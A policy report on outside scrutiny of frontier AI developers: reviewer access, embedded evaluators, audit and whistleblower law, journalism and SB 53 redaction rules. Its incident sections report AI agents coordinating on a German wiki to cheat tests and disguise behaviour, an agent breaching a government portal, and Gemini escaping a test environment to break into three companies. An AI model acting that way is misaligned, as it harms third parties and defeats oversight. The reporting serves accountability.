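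OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a high-level account of the scope and terms. The team's private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 into the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. This is a loss for readers, because an agent's exact words can help them judge what it understood about its own conduct.

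METR and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they had failed to agree on an important one, METR would have disclosed this in a statement at the top of the report. In the published statement, METR wrote that, except where the text notes otherwise, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The right to disclose such disagreements is useful and reveals none of the developer's secrets, but it covers only material the reviewers have seen, and the limits on scope kept them from seeing a good deal.

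| Review | What the reviewers saw | The developer's control over the text | How it used that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data and written answers; one interview | A check for confidential information | No changes |
| Anthropic sabotage report, March 2026 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to questions | Redaction and a general veto | METR reworded one minor point |
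| Anthropic section on automated research, May 2026 | A supplementary document with the survey questions and some monitoring results | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Four companies' answers to a detailed questionnaire | Silent withdrawal; redaction or anonymisation | Some supporting details came out without a note |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, August 2026 | Messages, files and transcripts from a limited period | Redaction of non-public information, except the general scope and terms | 30 raw extracts allowed; some figures removed |

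METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run the company's models. The credits are an awkward kind of support, though analysing so much data without them would have been difficult. METR probably depends less on any single developer's money than a small consultancy would. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on developers for access.

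Reviewers are also another target for thieves. The same month, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer could fairly cite this incident when asking a reviewer to work on its premises, but it is a weak reason to refuse access altogether.

### Embedded evaluators

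An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a longer period, with access to its systems and staff, instead of waiting for a finished document. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies have hosted shorter visits. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks on the company's monitoring of its own agents. Both exercises exposed new vulnerabilities. The visitors had a defined task, whereas an embedded evaluator should be able to follow up a worrying answer in another part of the company.

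OpenAI made its first arrangements under the new approach in November, for the four evaluations described earlier. Apollo has a much wider right to publish than Transluce, so the label "embedded" is a poor guide to what the public will learn. A permanent presence would probably help most in checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which none of the four evaluations covers.

Anthropic's progress is harder to judge. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report continue a practice that began about a year before the pledge, and they do not show that any evaluator has taken up an ongoing position inside the company.

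### Audits and access under the law

A developer that promises access voluntarily can also narrow it. Illinois's SB 315, unlike California's SB 53, instead requires annual audits from 2028. Law firms disagree about whether the state will receive a full report, a redacted one, or a report only if it asks.

The statute's text takes precedence over the summaries, and its three readings would have very different effects. If officials received the full report, they could compare it with the public version and object to a cut. A redacted copy would leave them little better placed than an ordinary reader. A right to request the full report would be nearly as good as automatic delivery if officials used it routinely, but an understaffed office might wait for a scandal before asking.

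The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines, so it does not cover safety cases for AI models as such. Its strictest duties are for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these services must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The fee may not depend on the result. An auditor who could not examine something must explain why in the report.

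The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Article 42(5) allows the public version to omit confidential information and material that could endanger security or harm users. The company must then send the complete report to the European Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for the cuts. The company first decides what to remove, but both authorities can see what it removed. An AI audit law could copy this rule almost unchanged.

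Article 40 gives vetted researchers a separate route to a platform's internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks her independence from commercial interests, her funding, her data security and her need for the data. She must belong to a research organisation, which rules out most journalists, and must promise to make her results freely available to the public. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

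The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, arguing either that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. At an AI developer, a similar rule might let a researcher study the records of a monitoring trial on the company's computers when the company refuses to send her a copy. She would also choose her own research question, whereas OpenAI's visitors in August could choose theirs only within the agreed scope.

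California's legislature has considered two bills on who should count as a competent reviewer. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek review, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. Enrolment would make it easier to trace a careless auditor across clients, but it would not give auditors access to confidential material.

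Federal practice relies on voluntary commitments. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. Its value will depend on the companies' contracts with their auditors, which could require anything from a week of reading policies to months of testing whether employees follow them.

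*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a way to report that difference. It defines four "AI Assurance Levels", rising from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If a report stated the level, readers would know how thorough the audit was without learning what the auditor saw. METR's six days at OpenAI would rank near the bottom, however careful the work.

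## Journalists: an audience with few formal rights of access

Outside reviewers see confidential material through an agreement with a developer or a legal right of access. Journalists seldom have either. California's SB 53 does not mention the press. Under the act, some reports go to state officials in confidence, and everyone else sees only what developers publish. The laws of New York and Illinois and the EU's AI Act appear to divide access in the same way.

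Journalists can report a critical safety incident through the channel that SB 53 creates for the public. But California's Office of Emergency Services has to review only the reports that developers send, and the act doesn't require it to reply to journalists. They therefore depend on people who already have the material, or on evidence they can find themselves.

### How journalists get the material

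| Route | What binds the journalist | What protects the source |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing under embargo | Her promise to wait until a set time | The company has authorised the briefing, so the source needs little protection |
| Records request | Nothing, once the agency releases the document | The agency acts under a legal duty |
| Leaked document | Any promise she made to the source | Her silence, backed in many US states by a shield law |
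| Employee who speaks openly | The terms of the interview | Very little in the United States; conditional protection in the EU |
| Person or company whose system was affected | Usually nothing | The source normally owes the developer no confidentiality |

An embargo lets a reporter read a document early if she agrees to hold her story. For a long system card, early access can give her time to call an expert before the company's summary shapes coverage. The embargo is a promise, not normally a legal duty, and the usual penalty for breaking it is exclusion from the next briefing. A reporter who receives an "embargoed" announcement without agreeing to the terms has no obligation to hold her story.

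Some promises are legally binding. A signed confidentiality agreement is a contract, and US courts have also enforced a less formal promise. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two Minnesota newspapers named a source after promising not to, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held by five to four that the First Amendment's protections for speech and the press did not bar his claim. A company that could prove a loss from a broken embargo might try a similar argument.

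Journalists get little from records requests because of the exemptions described earlier. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports to the Attorney General. From 2027 the Attorney General must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of those reports, which may at least show whether employees use the channel.

Affected organisations have their own evidence, such as server logs, that does not come from the developer. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it, and before Hugging Face knew whose agents were involved. But an organisation can only talk about an intrusion it knows about. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal but waited a month to tell the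 government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. If a journalist had asked the Australian government about the breach during that month, it could have honestly denied it.

### The German wiki

Reuters's story of September 4, 2026, republished as NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, combined public traces of AI agents' activity with leaks. In late August, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had been searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. On DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, they found more than 15,000 edits by agents that were exchanging ways to cheat on tests and disguise their behaviour. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups.

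The researchers gave their report exclusively to Reuters. About half the agents used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI. Server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. Each clue is weak alone, since an agent can call itself anything, but together they made a good case. Much of this evidence was public, so other people could check it without OpenAI's permission.

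Public traces could not establish what OpenAI's management knew, so Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who said officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said some insiders, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one. Readers cannot settle this disagreement because they don't know who the sources are or how much they saw.

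Reuters and the researchers refused to let OpenAI read the report before publication, and the company said it could not respond meaningfully to a document it had not reviewed. The complaint was fair because OpenAI had records that might have exposed a mistake. But early access would also have let the company publish its own version first. Reporters can reduce the problem by putting each specific allegation to the company without sharing the whole report.

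In this case, the press revealed one event and also changed OpenAI's general rule on disclosure. The day after the story appeared, OpenAI said that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. Later that month, it introduced its framework for reporting misalignment. A Reuters report carried by the broadcaster CNA said that OpenAI had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

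Officials had less visible success. Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). The same article reports that the European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had an incident report about the wiki but would not say when the report had arrived, so the public could not tell whether the regulator had learned of the incident from OpenAI or from the news. In *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), members of the European Parliament urged the AI Office to use its new powers instead of relying on companies to report themselves.

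The discovery also showed other researchers where to look, and Fortune (2026) soon described more websites with similar activity. The method works only when agents leave public traces.

### Gemini's intrusions

Outsiders had much less to find in Google's case. In May 2026 the security firm Irregular was testing whether Gemini could extract information from a simulated company that had the same name as a real one. Someone had mistakenly left the test system connected to the internet. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* describes how the model guessed a password to enter one real network and used exposed login details to enter two others.

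Irregular informed Google in late July. Google notified the three companies and federal authorities, but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked questions, nearly two months later by Fischer and Presta's count. The affected parties and the government were thus in a higher disclosure tier than everyone else until the newspaper's questions led Google to make the basic facts public.

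Google gave the Journal two reasons for its silence, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*: the intrusions had caused no harm, and they did not count as misalignment because Gemini stopped after identifying the systems as real. Google also compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for weaknesses and report them. This is a poor comparison because bounty hunters work under rules that the system's owner sets, and these three companies had not agreed to any testing.

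The claim that Gemini stopped on its own matters more, and only someone with the logs could confirm it. The Journal obtained an admission and an explanation, but readers still do not know the companies' names or the exact model. Google described changes to its testing arrangements with Irregular but, unlike OpenAI, did not promise new disclosure rules.

### The employee who talks to a reporter

The unnamed people in the Reuters story took a considerable risk. Suppose the colleague who objected to the monitoring trial in the invented safety case sends her objection to a newspaper. SB 53 would protect her if she took it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who could investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list newspapers.

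An employee who reports to the right recipient still qualifies only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. She also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's AI transparency law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. An employee who reported the wiki episode might well have failed to meet this second requirement, because messages about cheating on tests fall far short of the scale of catastrophe the act requires.

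Where the protection applies, the employee need only show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 also preserves California's general whistleblower law, which covers other employees but likewise protects only reports to public bodies and people inside the company. New York's general law extends to reports of dangers that break no rule, provided the employee tells a supervisor or a public body.

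Federal trade secret law has the same gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who confides a secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation, but not to a person who gives it to a reporter. US labour law protects many employees who talk to the press about their working conditions, but a danger to the public would rarely count as a working condition.

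Contracts can silence former employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Publicity helped him more than the law did, but an unknown employee with a less striking story could not count on the same coverage.

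Congress has considered several remedies, chiefly the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law. The recipients named in the bill's text include regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies and members of Congress, but again not the press. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill also protects internal reports.

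The omission is a choice, because the standard comes from a law that also covers disclosures to the press. The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects disclosures to anyone unless a statute specifically forbids them or the material is classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. Congress could extend the same protection to employees of AI companies and still exclude hazardous information by statute.

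Grassley tried to pass his AI whistleblower bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which lawmakers were still negotiating in November, as Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* shows. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader AI bill, contains its own version of the protections. Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), considered it still unclear on December 1 what they would do about AI.

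EU law does protect some disclosures to the press. Under Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive, a person may go public in any of these circumstances:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in the time allowed. An authority has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
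- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, and a disclosure that meets its conditions is not an unlawful disclosure of trade secrets. The waiting period is long for fast-moving events. An employee who reported the wiki episode to the AI Office in mid-August would have had to wait until at least mid-November, unless she could rely on one of the other two conditions. The directive also requires a suspected breach of EU law, so it does not cover dangers that no rule addresses. An employee in San Francisco would struggle to rely on it at all.

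### What the newspaper may publish

A US newspaper that receives the invented objection is much safer legally than the woman who sent it. The leading case is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two Pennsylvania teachers' union officials, one of whom talked about blowing off school board members' front porches. A radio host received the tape and broadcast it. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was not liable, because he had no part in the illegal recording, had obtained the tape lawfully and was airing a matter of public concern.

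The ruling protects less than journalists might hope. The majority expressly did not decide whether its reasoning covers trade secrets, and a developer would probably claim that the leaked material was a trade secret. Two of the six justices in the majority joined on narrower grounds and stressed the threat of violence on the tape. A reporter who helps her source break into a system cannot rely on the case, because she has taken part in the illegality. But a leaked objection to a safety trial is of great public concern, and a court would be reluctant to punish its publication.

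In the EU, the newspaper could rely on Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. Courts must dismiss a trade secrets claim if the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret in exercising freedom of expression, including the freedom and pluralism of the media. A separate ground protects anyone who reveals misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Unlike *Bartnicki*, the article addresses trade secrets directly, though national courts still have to decide whether a given story qualifies. Article 5 provides a defence to a lawsuit but doesn't give journalists a right to receive information.

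Neither rule stops a company from looking for the leaker. Shield laws limit a court's power to make a reporter identify her source, but they don't protect an employee whom the company traces through its own computer logs.

### Journalists as vetted researchers

One possible reform would give investigative journalists the same tier of access as outside reviewers, much as Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to platforms' data. Reporters could read the unredacted safety case on the developer's premises and write about it without revealing hazardous information. They might ask questions that a technical evaluator's contract does not cover, and their income would not depend on the developer inviting them back.

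Somebody would have to decide who counts as a journalist. A rule based on employment by a news organisation would exclude the researchers who found the wiki. A California court took a broader view in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Apple had sought the sources of leaked product plans, and the court extended the state's shield law to the websites that had published them. Vetting could likewise consider a person's published investigations and ability to keep data secure. Neither the developer nor the government should do the vetting, since both have an interest in excluding critics. Correspondents who cover the US Congress elect a committee of colleagues to handle accreditation, and a similar body could do so here.

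Reporters already accept some limits on publication. In Canada they read the federal budget in a closed room and wait for the finance minister's speech before publishing. Journalists who travelled with US forces in Iraq in 2003 agreed not to reveal certain operational details, under rules expressly not intended to suppress embarrassing information. But in October 2025 most major news organisations gave up their Pentagon passes rather than accept rules under which officials could treat reporters as a security risk for seeking unauthorised information. Many reporters would probably agree to withhold a short list of hazardous details, but not to give the developer a general right to approve the text.

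Even a short list has a drawback. If the reporter later receives the same detail from a leak, the developer can accuse her of breaking her agreement, and she may have to reveal something about her source to defend herself. A newsroom could let only one reporter read the file, but small outlets do not have the staff for this.

Selective access may also make coverage more favourable. *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2004) found that reporters embedded with US troops in Iraq wrote about the military more favourably than other reporters. The embedded reporters depended on soldiers for their safety, so the effect of a week in a reading room should be smaller. It would still be sensible to choose among qualified applicants by lot, forbid the developer to exclude anyone for past coverage, and have reporters state the terms of access in each story.

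The idea is worth trying under those conditions, but it probably would not have led to either of the autumn's stories. A vetted reporter reads the file a company compiles, and OpenAI and Google had each decided that its episode did not need public disclosure. Legal protection for employees who go to the press after official channels fail would do more to make such cases public.

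## The public version and who checks the redactions

Readers who have no leaked copy, contract or right of access can see only what the developer publishes. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish two kinds of safety document. New York will follow in 2027, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for summaries. All three let developers remove passages before publishing, and none requires anyone outside the company to tell the public whether the cuts were justified.

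### What developers must publish

The first document in California is the frontier AI framework, which SB 53 requires a large developer to publish, comply with and review at least once a year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from internal use. The act sets no standards for any of these subjects, so a developer must explain its approach to thresholds but can choose the thresholds itself. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

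The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. It states basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. All of this can go into a system card. The developer of the invented hacking model would therefore have to summarise its safeguard test, but the act does not specify whether the summary must include the figure of 10 successes in 500 attempts.

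New York's RAISE Act will require the same two kinds of document, so a developer could presumably write one set for both states.

The EU's Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report describes the assessment results and safeguards at a high level. The developer may remove material that would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The AI Office therefore gets a nearly complete report, while the European public may get less information than Californians do.

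### What developers publish by choice

Some developers publish much more. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage; and loss of control. The company keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

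California can penalise a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which for Anthropic is presumably the compliance document rather than the voluntary policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. If Anthropic breaks a promise in that fuller document, it may therefore damage only its reputation.

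Anthropic's risk reports are also largely voluntary. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that the August 2026 edition ran to 186 pages and revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026), once sceptical of these reports, welcomes them because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He found the August report moderately reassuring on the presumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which nobody who has only the public version can test.

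Other companies have disclosed less. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that had kept a promise made at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework, and six that had not.

### SB 53's redaction rule

Suppose the developer of the hacking model decides to publish its whole safety case as part of its transparency report, with some passages removed. SB 53 would take it through five steps:

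1. The developer needs a permitted ground for each redaction. There are five: its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with federal or state law.
2. The redaction must be "necessary" to protect that interest. The steps that exploit an unfixed weakness would easily qualify. The fact that there are three such weaknesses probably would not.
3. The published version must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. "Settings of the monitoring software, removed because they would help attackers avoid it" would be enough.
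4. The developer must keep the removed text for five years.
5. The text that remains must not mislead. The ban on false or misleading statements, described earlier, also covers how a developer manages catastrophic risk and, for a large developer, whether it follows its framework.

The grounds are narrower than the seven discussed earlier, and neither list includes embarrassment. Personal data and other companies' secrets qualify only if a law protects them, and a test question the developer wants to reuse would have to count as a trade secret or a danger to the public.

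The fifth step also covers what a developer says elsewhere, including in a voluntary risk report. If the hacking model's developer blacked out a colleague's well-founded objection to the monitoring trial and then called the trial realistic, that statement could be misleading even though the redaction was labelled, and the Attorney General could then sue.

The Attorney General could also base an argument on the word "necessary". The act penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. But the act gives officials no right to see the removed text, so they would have only a suspicious-looking label to start from.

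The first four steps do not apply to anything the developer never writes down. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer could leave out the monitoring trial without giving a ground or a label. Only the ban on misleading statements limits such omissions.

### Published reports with parts missing

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". The company redacted text where publication would directly increase the risk of misuse, or would reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree that the public benefit did not justify. Its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) used almost the same wording. The second criterion requires the company to weigh its commercial interest against the public's, which SB 53 does not require. Anthropic does this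 weighing itself, although it asked internal and external reviewers to comment on the result. One of them, METR (2026), saw the five redacted passages and raised the minor objections described earlier.

A reader of the public version can follow and criticise the argument. For example, Anthropic first claims that its usual training is unlikely to produce a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals. Part of the evidence is that the previous model, Opus 4.5, was widely used without warning signs. Anthropic points out that a model could in principle behave well for months to avoid being caught. It considers this very unlikely at current levels of ability, and readers can judge its reasons.

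The evidence is harder to check. To support its view that training does not reward power-seeking, Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extensive information about each of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It asked the model to score each environment from 0 to 100 for signs that the task might encourage power-seeking. None scored above 18. The report prints the scoring instructions, so readers can judge whether they cover the right signs and whether one Claude model is a suitable judge of the tasks used to train the next. But readers cannot inspect the environments, and the report does not say which ones were in the "small minority" on which the scoring failed to run. None of this is marked as redacted, because the environments were never part of the text.

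Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) contains a more drastic cut. One entry in its table of contents reads "[Appendix redacted]". The entry falls between an appendix on the company's protection levels and one on the security of its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A reader might guess that the missing appendix also concerns security. The table of contents doesn't give its title, or its length, since the next appendix starts on the same page. The entry also doesn't show which of the report's conclusions depend on the appendix, and even a vague title would usually be better than none.

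SB 53's duty to describe redactions may not apply to this report. Anthropic published it under its own policy and says it may meet some regulatory requirements but is not designed to cover them all.

The August report went further and redacted an entire incident. Anthropic had a Claude model review the report and published its criticisms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one criticism was that the incident was among the most informative about the model's alignment and that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model reviewing its own developer is a poor substitute for an independent reader, as the review acknowledged, but without it the public would have known only that an incident was missing, not how much it mattered.

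### Hattingh's two criticisms

On September 15, 2025, two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, the legal scholar Julius Hattingh published *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, a critique of draft bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Hattingh accepts that developers have valuable secrets that the law should protect, but argues that the bills protected them too completely.

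Hattingh first objects that a developer could lawfully hide facts the public needs to understand a danger. The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover training data, system prompts, knowledge of what does not work, and possibly the mere fact that a company has achieved some capability. He imagines a developer that invents a highly efficient safety test that any competitor could copy after learning the basic idea. The developer could redact the entire procedure and still comply fully. It would also struggle to write an informative label, because the label might reveal the idea.

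His second criticism is that nobody tests whether a claimed secret really is one. Courts usually settle the question only when someone sues. Until then, a company with a plausible argument can redact a passage it wants to hide for other reasons.

He proposes a remedy for each. The first is a public-interest exception, which would bar a developer from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needed it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the same passage on another ground, such as public safety. For the hacking model, the exception would probably require the developer to disclose the size of the monitoring trial, if it had claimed that as a trade secret, but not the software's settings.

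The second remedy is a procedure for contesting redactions. The developer would send its proposed redactions and its reasons to the state Attorney General for review. If the Attorney General objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already require companies to justify secrecy claims to the government if challenged. The federal rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

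The enacted laws of California and New York contain neither remedy. New York's final text also moved away from Hattingh's position by dropping the Attorney General's right to ask for the unredacted framework, which he noted was in every draft except California's. Illinois enacted annual audits. When Hattingh reviewed the draft bills, he doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or the expertise to settle disputed claims of secrecy. An auditor who has to review a whole framework may well spend little time on the redactions.

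The EU comes closest to his second remedy. The AI Office has the full model report and can compare it with the public summary, although the Code has no procedure for contesting what the developer removed.

SB 53 is a little stronger than Hattingh's account of the drafts suggests. He read the drafts as allowing any redaction a developer considers necessary, but the enacted law allows only redactions that are actually necessary, which a court could decide for itself. He also does not discuss the ban on misleading statements. Neither point answers his first criticism, because a genuine trade secret stays protected no matter how relevant it is to safety.

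Under his exception, developers would still have considerable freedom over what to include in the first place, as Hattingh acknowledges. A company that feared losing an argument over a redaction could therefore leave the information out of the document altogether. He suggests that the law could also list things developers must always disclose, such as the descriptions of testing techniques that readers need to judge whether the tests are adequate.

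### Why a state cannot simply order publication

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so an order to publish one may be a taking.

The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To get permission to sell its pesticides, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data on their health, safety and environmental effects. Congress changed the law in 1978 so that the agency could disclose much of this data. The Supreme Court asked what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch:

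- Before October 1972, the law had not promised confidentiality, so disclosure would not be a taking.
- From then until the 1978 change, the law promised to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets. Disclosure would break that promise and would be a taking.
- After the change, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted it anyway, so disclosure would not be a taking.

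The Court left the law in force and held that Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of it. A state that loses such a case may therefore keep its law but have to pay compensation, though a large enough payment could have the same effect as striking the law down.

In a footnote to the decision, the Court explained that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors. If disclosure reveals that a product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the lost sales are therefore not a taking. By that reasoning, a developer could claim compensation if disclosure let rivals copy its safety test, but not if the test result alarmed customers.

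*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) went further in protecting companies. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, ruled the law unconstitutional. Hattingh explains that although the state had never promised secrecy, the court found that the companies could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. The judges who ruled for the companies did not all give the same reasons, and the decision does not bind courts in California or New York, but a developer there could still cite it.

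Early AI laws may affect what developers can later claim to have expected. Suppose a company spends five years developing safety tests while SB 53 lets it redact every trade secret. If California then orders it to publish the tests, the company can argue that it invested in reliance on the old rule. Its case would be weaker than Monsanto's, because permission to redact a document is not a promise to protect data that the government has collected, but it might still persuade a court that followed *Philip Morris*. California could cite *Monsanto* to argue that a company in an industry with a long history of public concern and regulation should expect the rules to change, though frontier AI, despite plenty of public concern, has only a short history of regulation.

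This is why Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more urgent of his remedies. Even if officials never used it, companies would know from the start that safety might override secrecy. SB 53 includes no such warning. The legislature could add one now with little difficulty, since a rule that applies only to future information is easier to defend.

A state could also offer developers something in return for publishing safety information. Hattingh mentions a proposed federal law that would give developers some protection from liability if they published it and redacted only trade secrets unrelated to safety. A developer that preferred secrecy could decline. *Philip Morris* casts doubt on whether permission to sell a product is a sufficient benefit, so the state may need to offer more than that.

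Ordering a company to publish raises a separate First Amendment issue because it compels the company to speak. Hattingh thinks states can meet this objection by demanding only factual commercial information reasonably related to safety. The number of attacks that get past a safeguard fits that description better than a developer's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Whether publication changes conduct

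Publication can inform readers without making companies behave better, and the evidence that it does both is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits and inspections in other industries. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when authorities had to disclose inspection results. Other studies of similar schemes found no benefit. An analysis of restaurant grading in ten jurisdictions found that grades were inflated and inconsistent, and that grading took inspectors' time away from more serious hazards.

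Restaurant grades probably help diners more than published frameworks would help AI customers. A diner can see the grade on the door and eat somewhere else, but few customers will read a framework before choosing a chatbot, and switching to a competitor would not protect them from a catastrophe. Specialists, journalists and officials are more likely to read the frameworks, and their reactions may matter more to a developer than those of ordinary users. The grading study is still a reason to worry that a small state office could spend its time arguing over the wording of redactions and have little left to examine the risks.

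Publication may improve the checkers' work. Raji and colleagues cite a study of the accounting firm PwC's audits that found confidentiality had prevented other researchers and campaign groups from verifying them. They also report that auditors with a public reputation for accuracy tend to be more accurate, particularly when they have conflicts of interest. They describe their review as selective, and none of these studies concerns frontier AI.

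Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers. One study in the review found that listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. That would be less than half a per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large.

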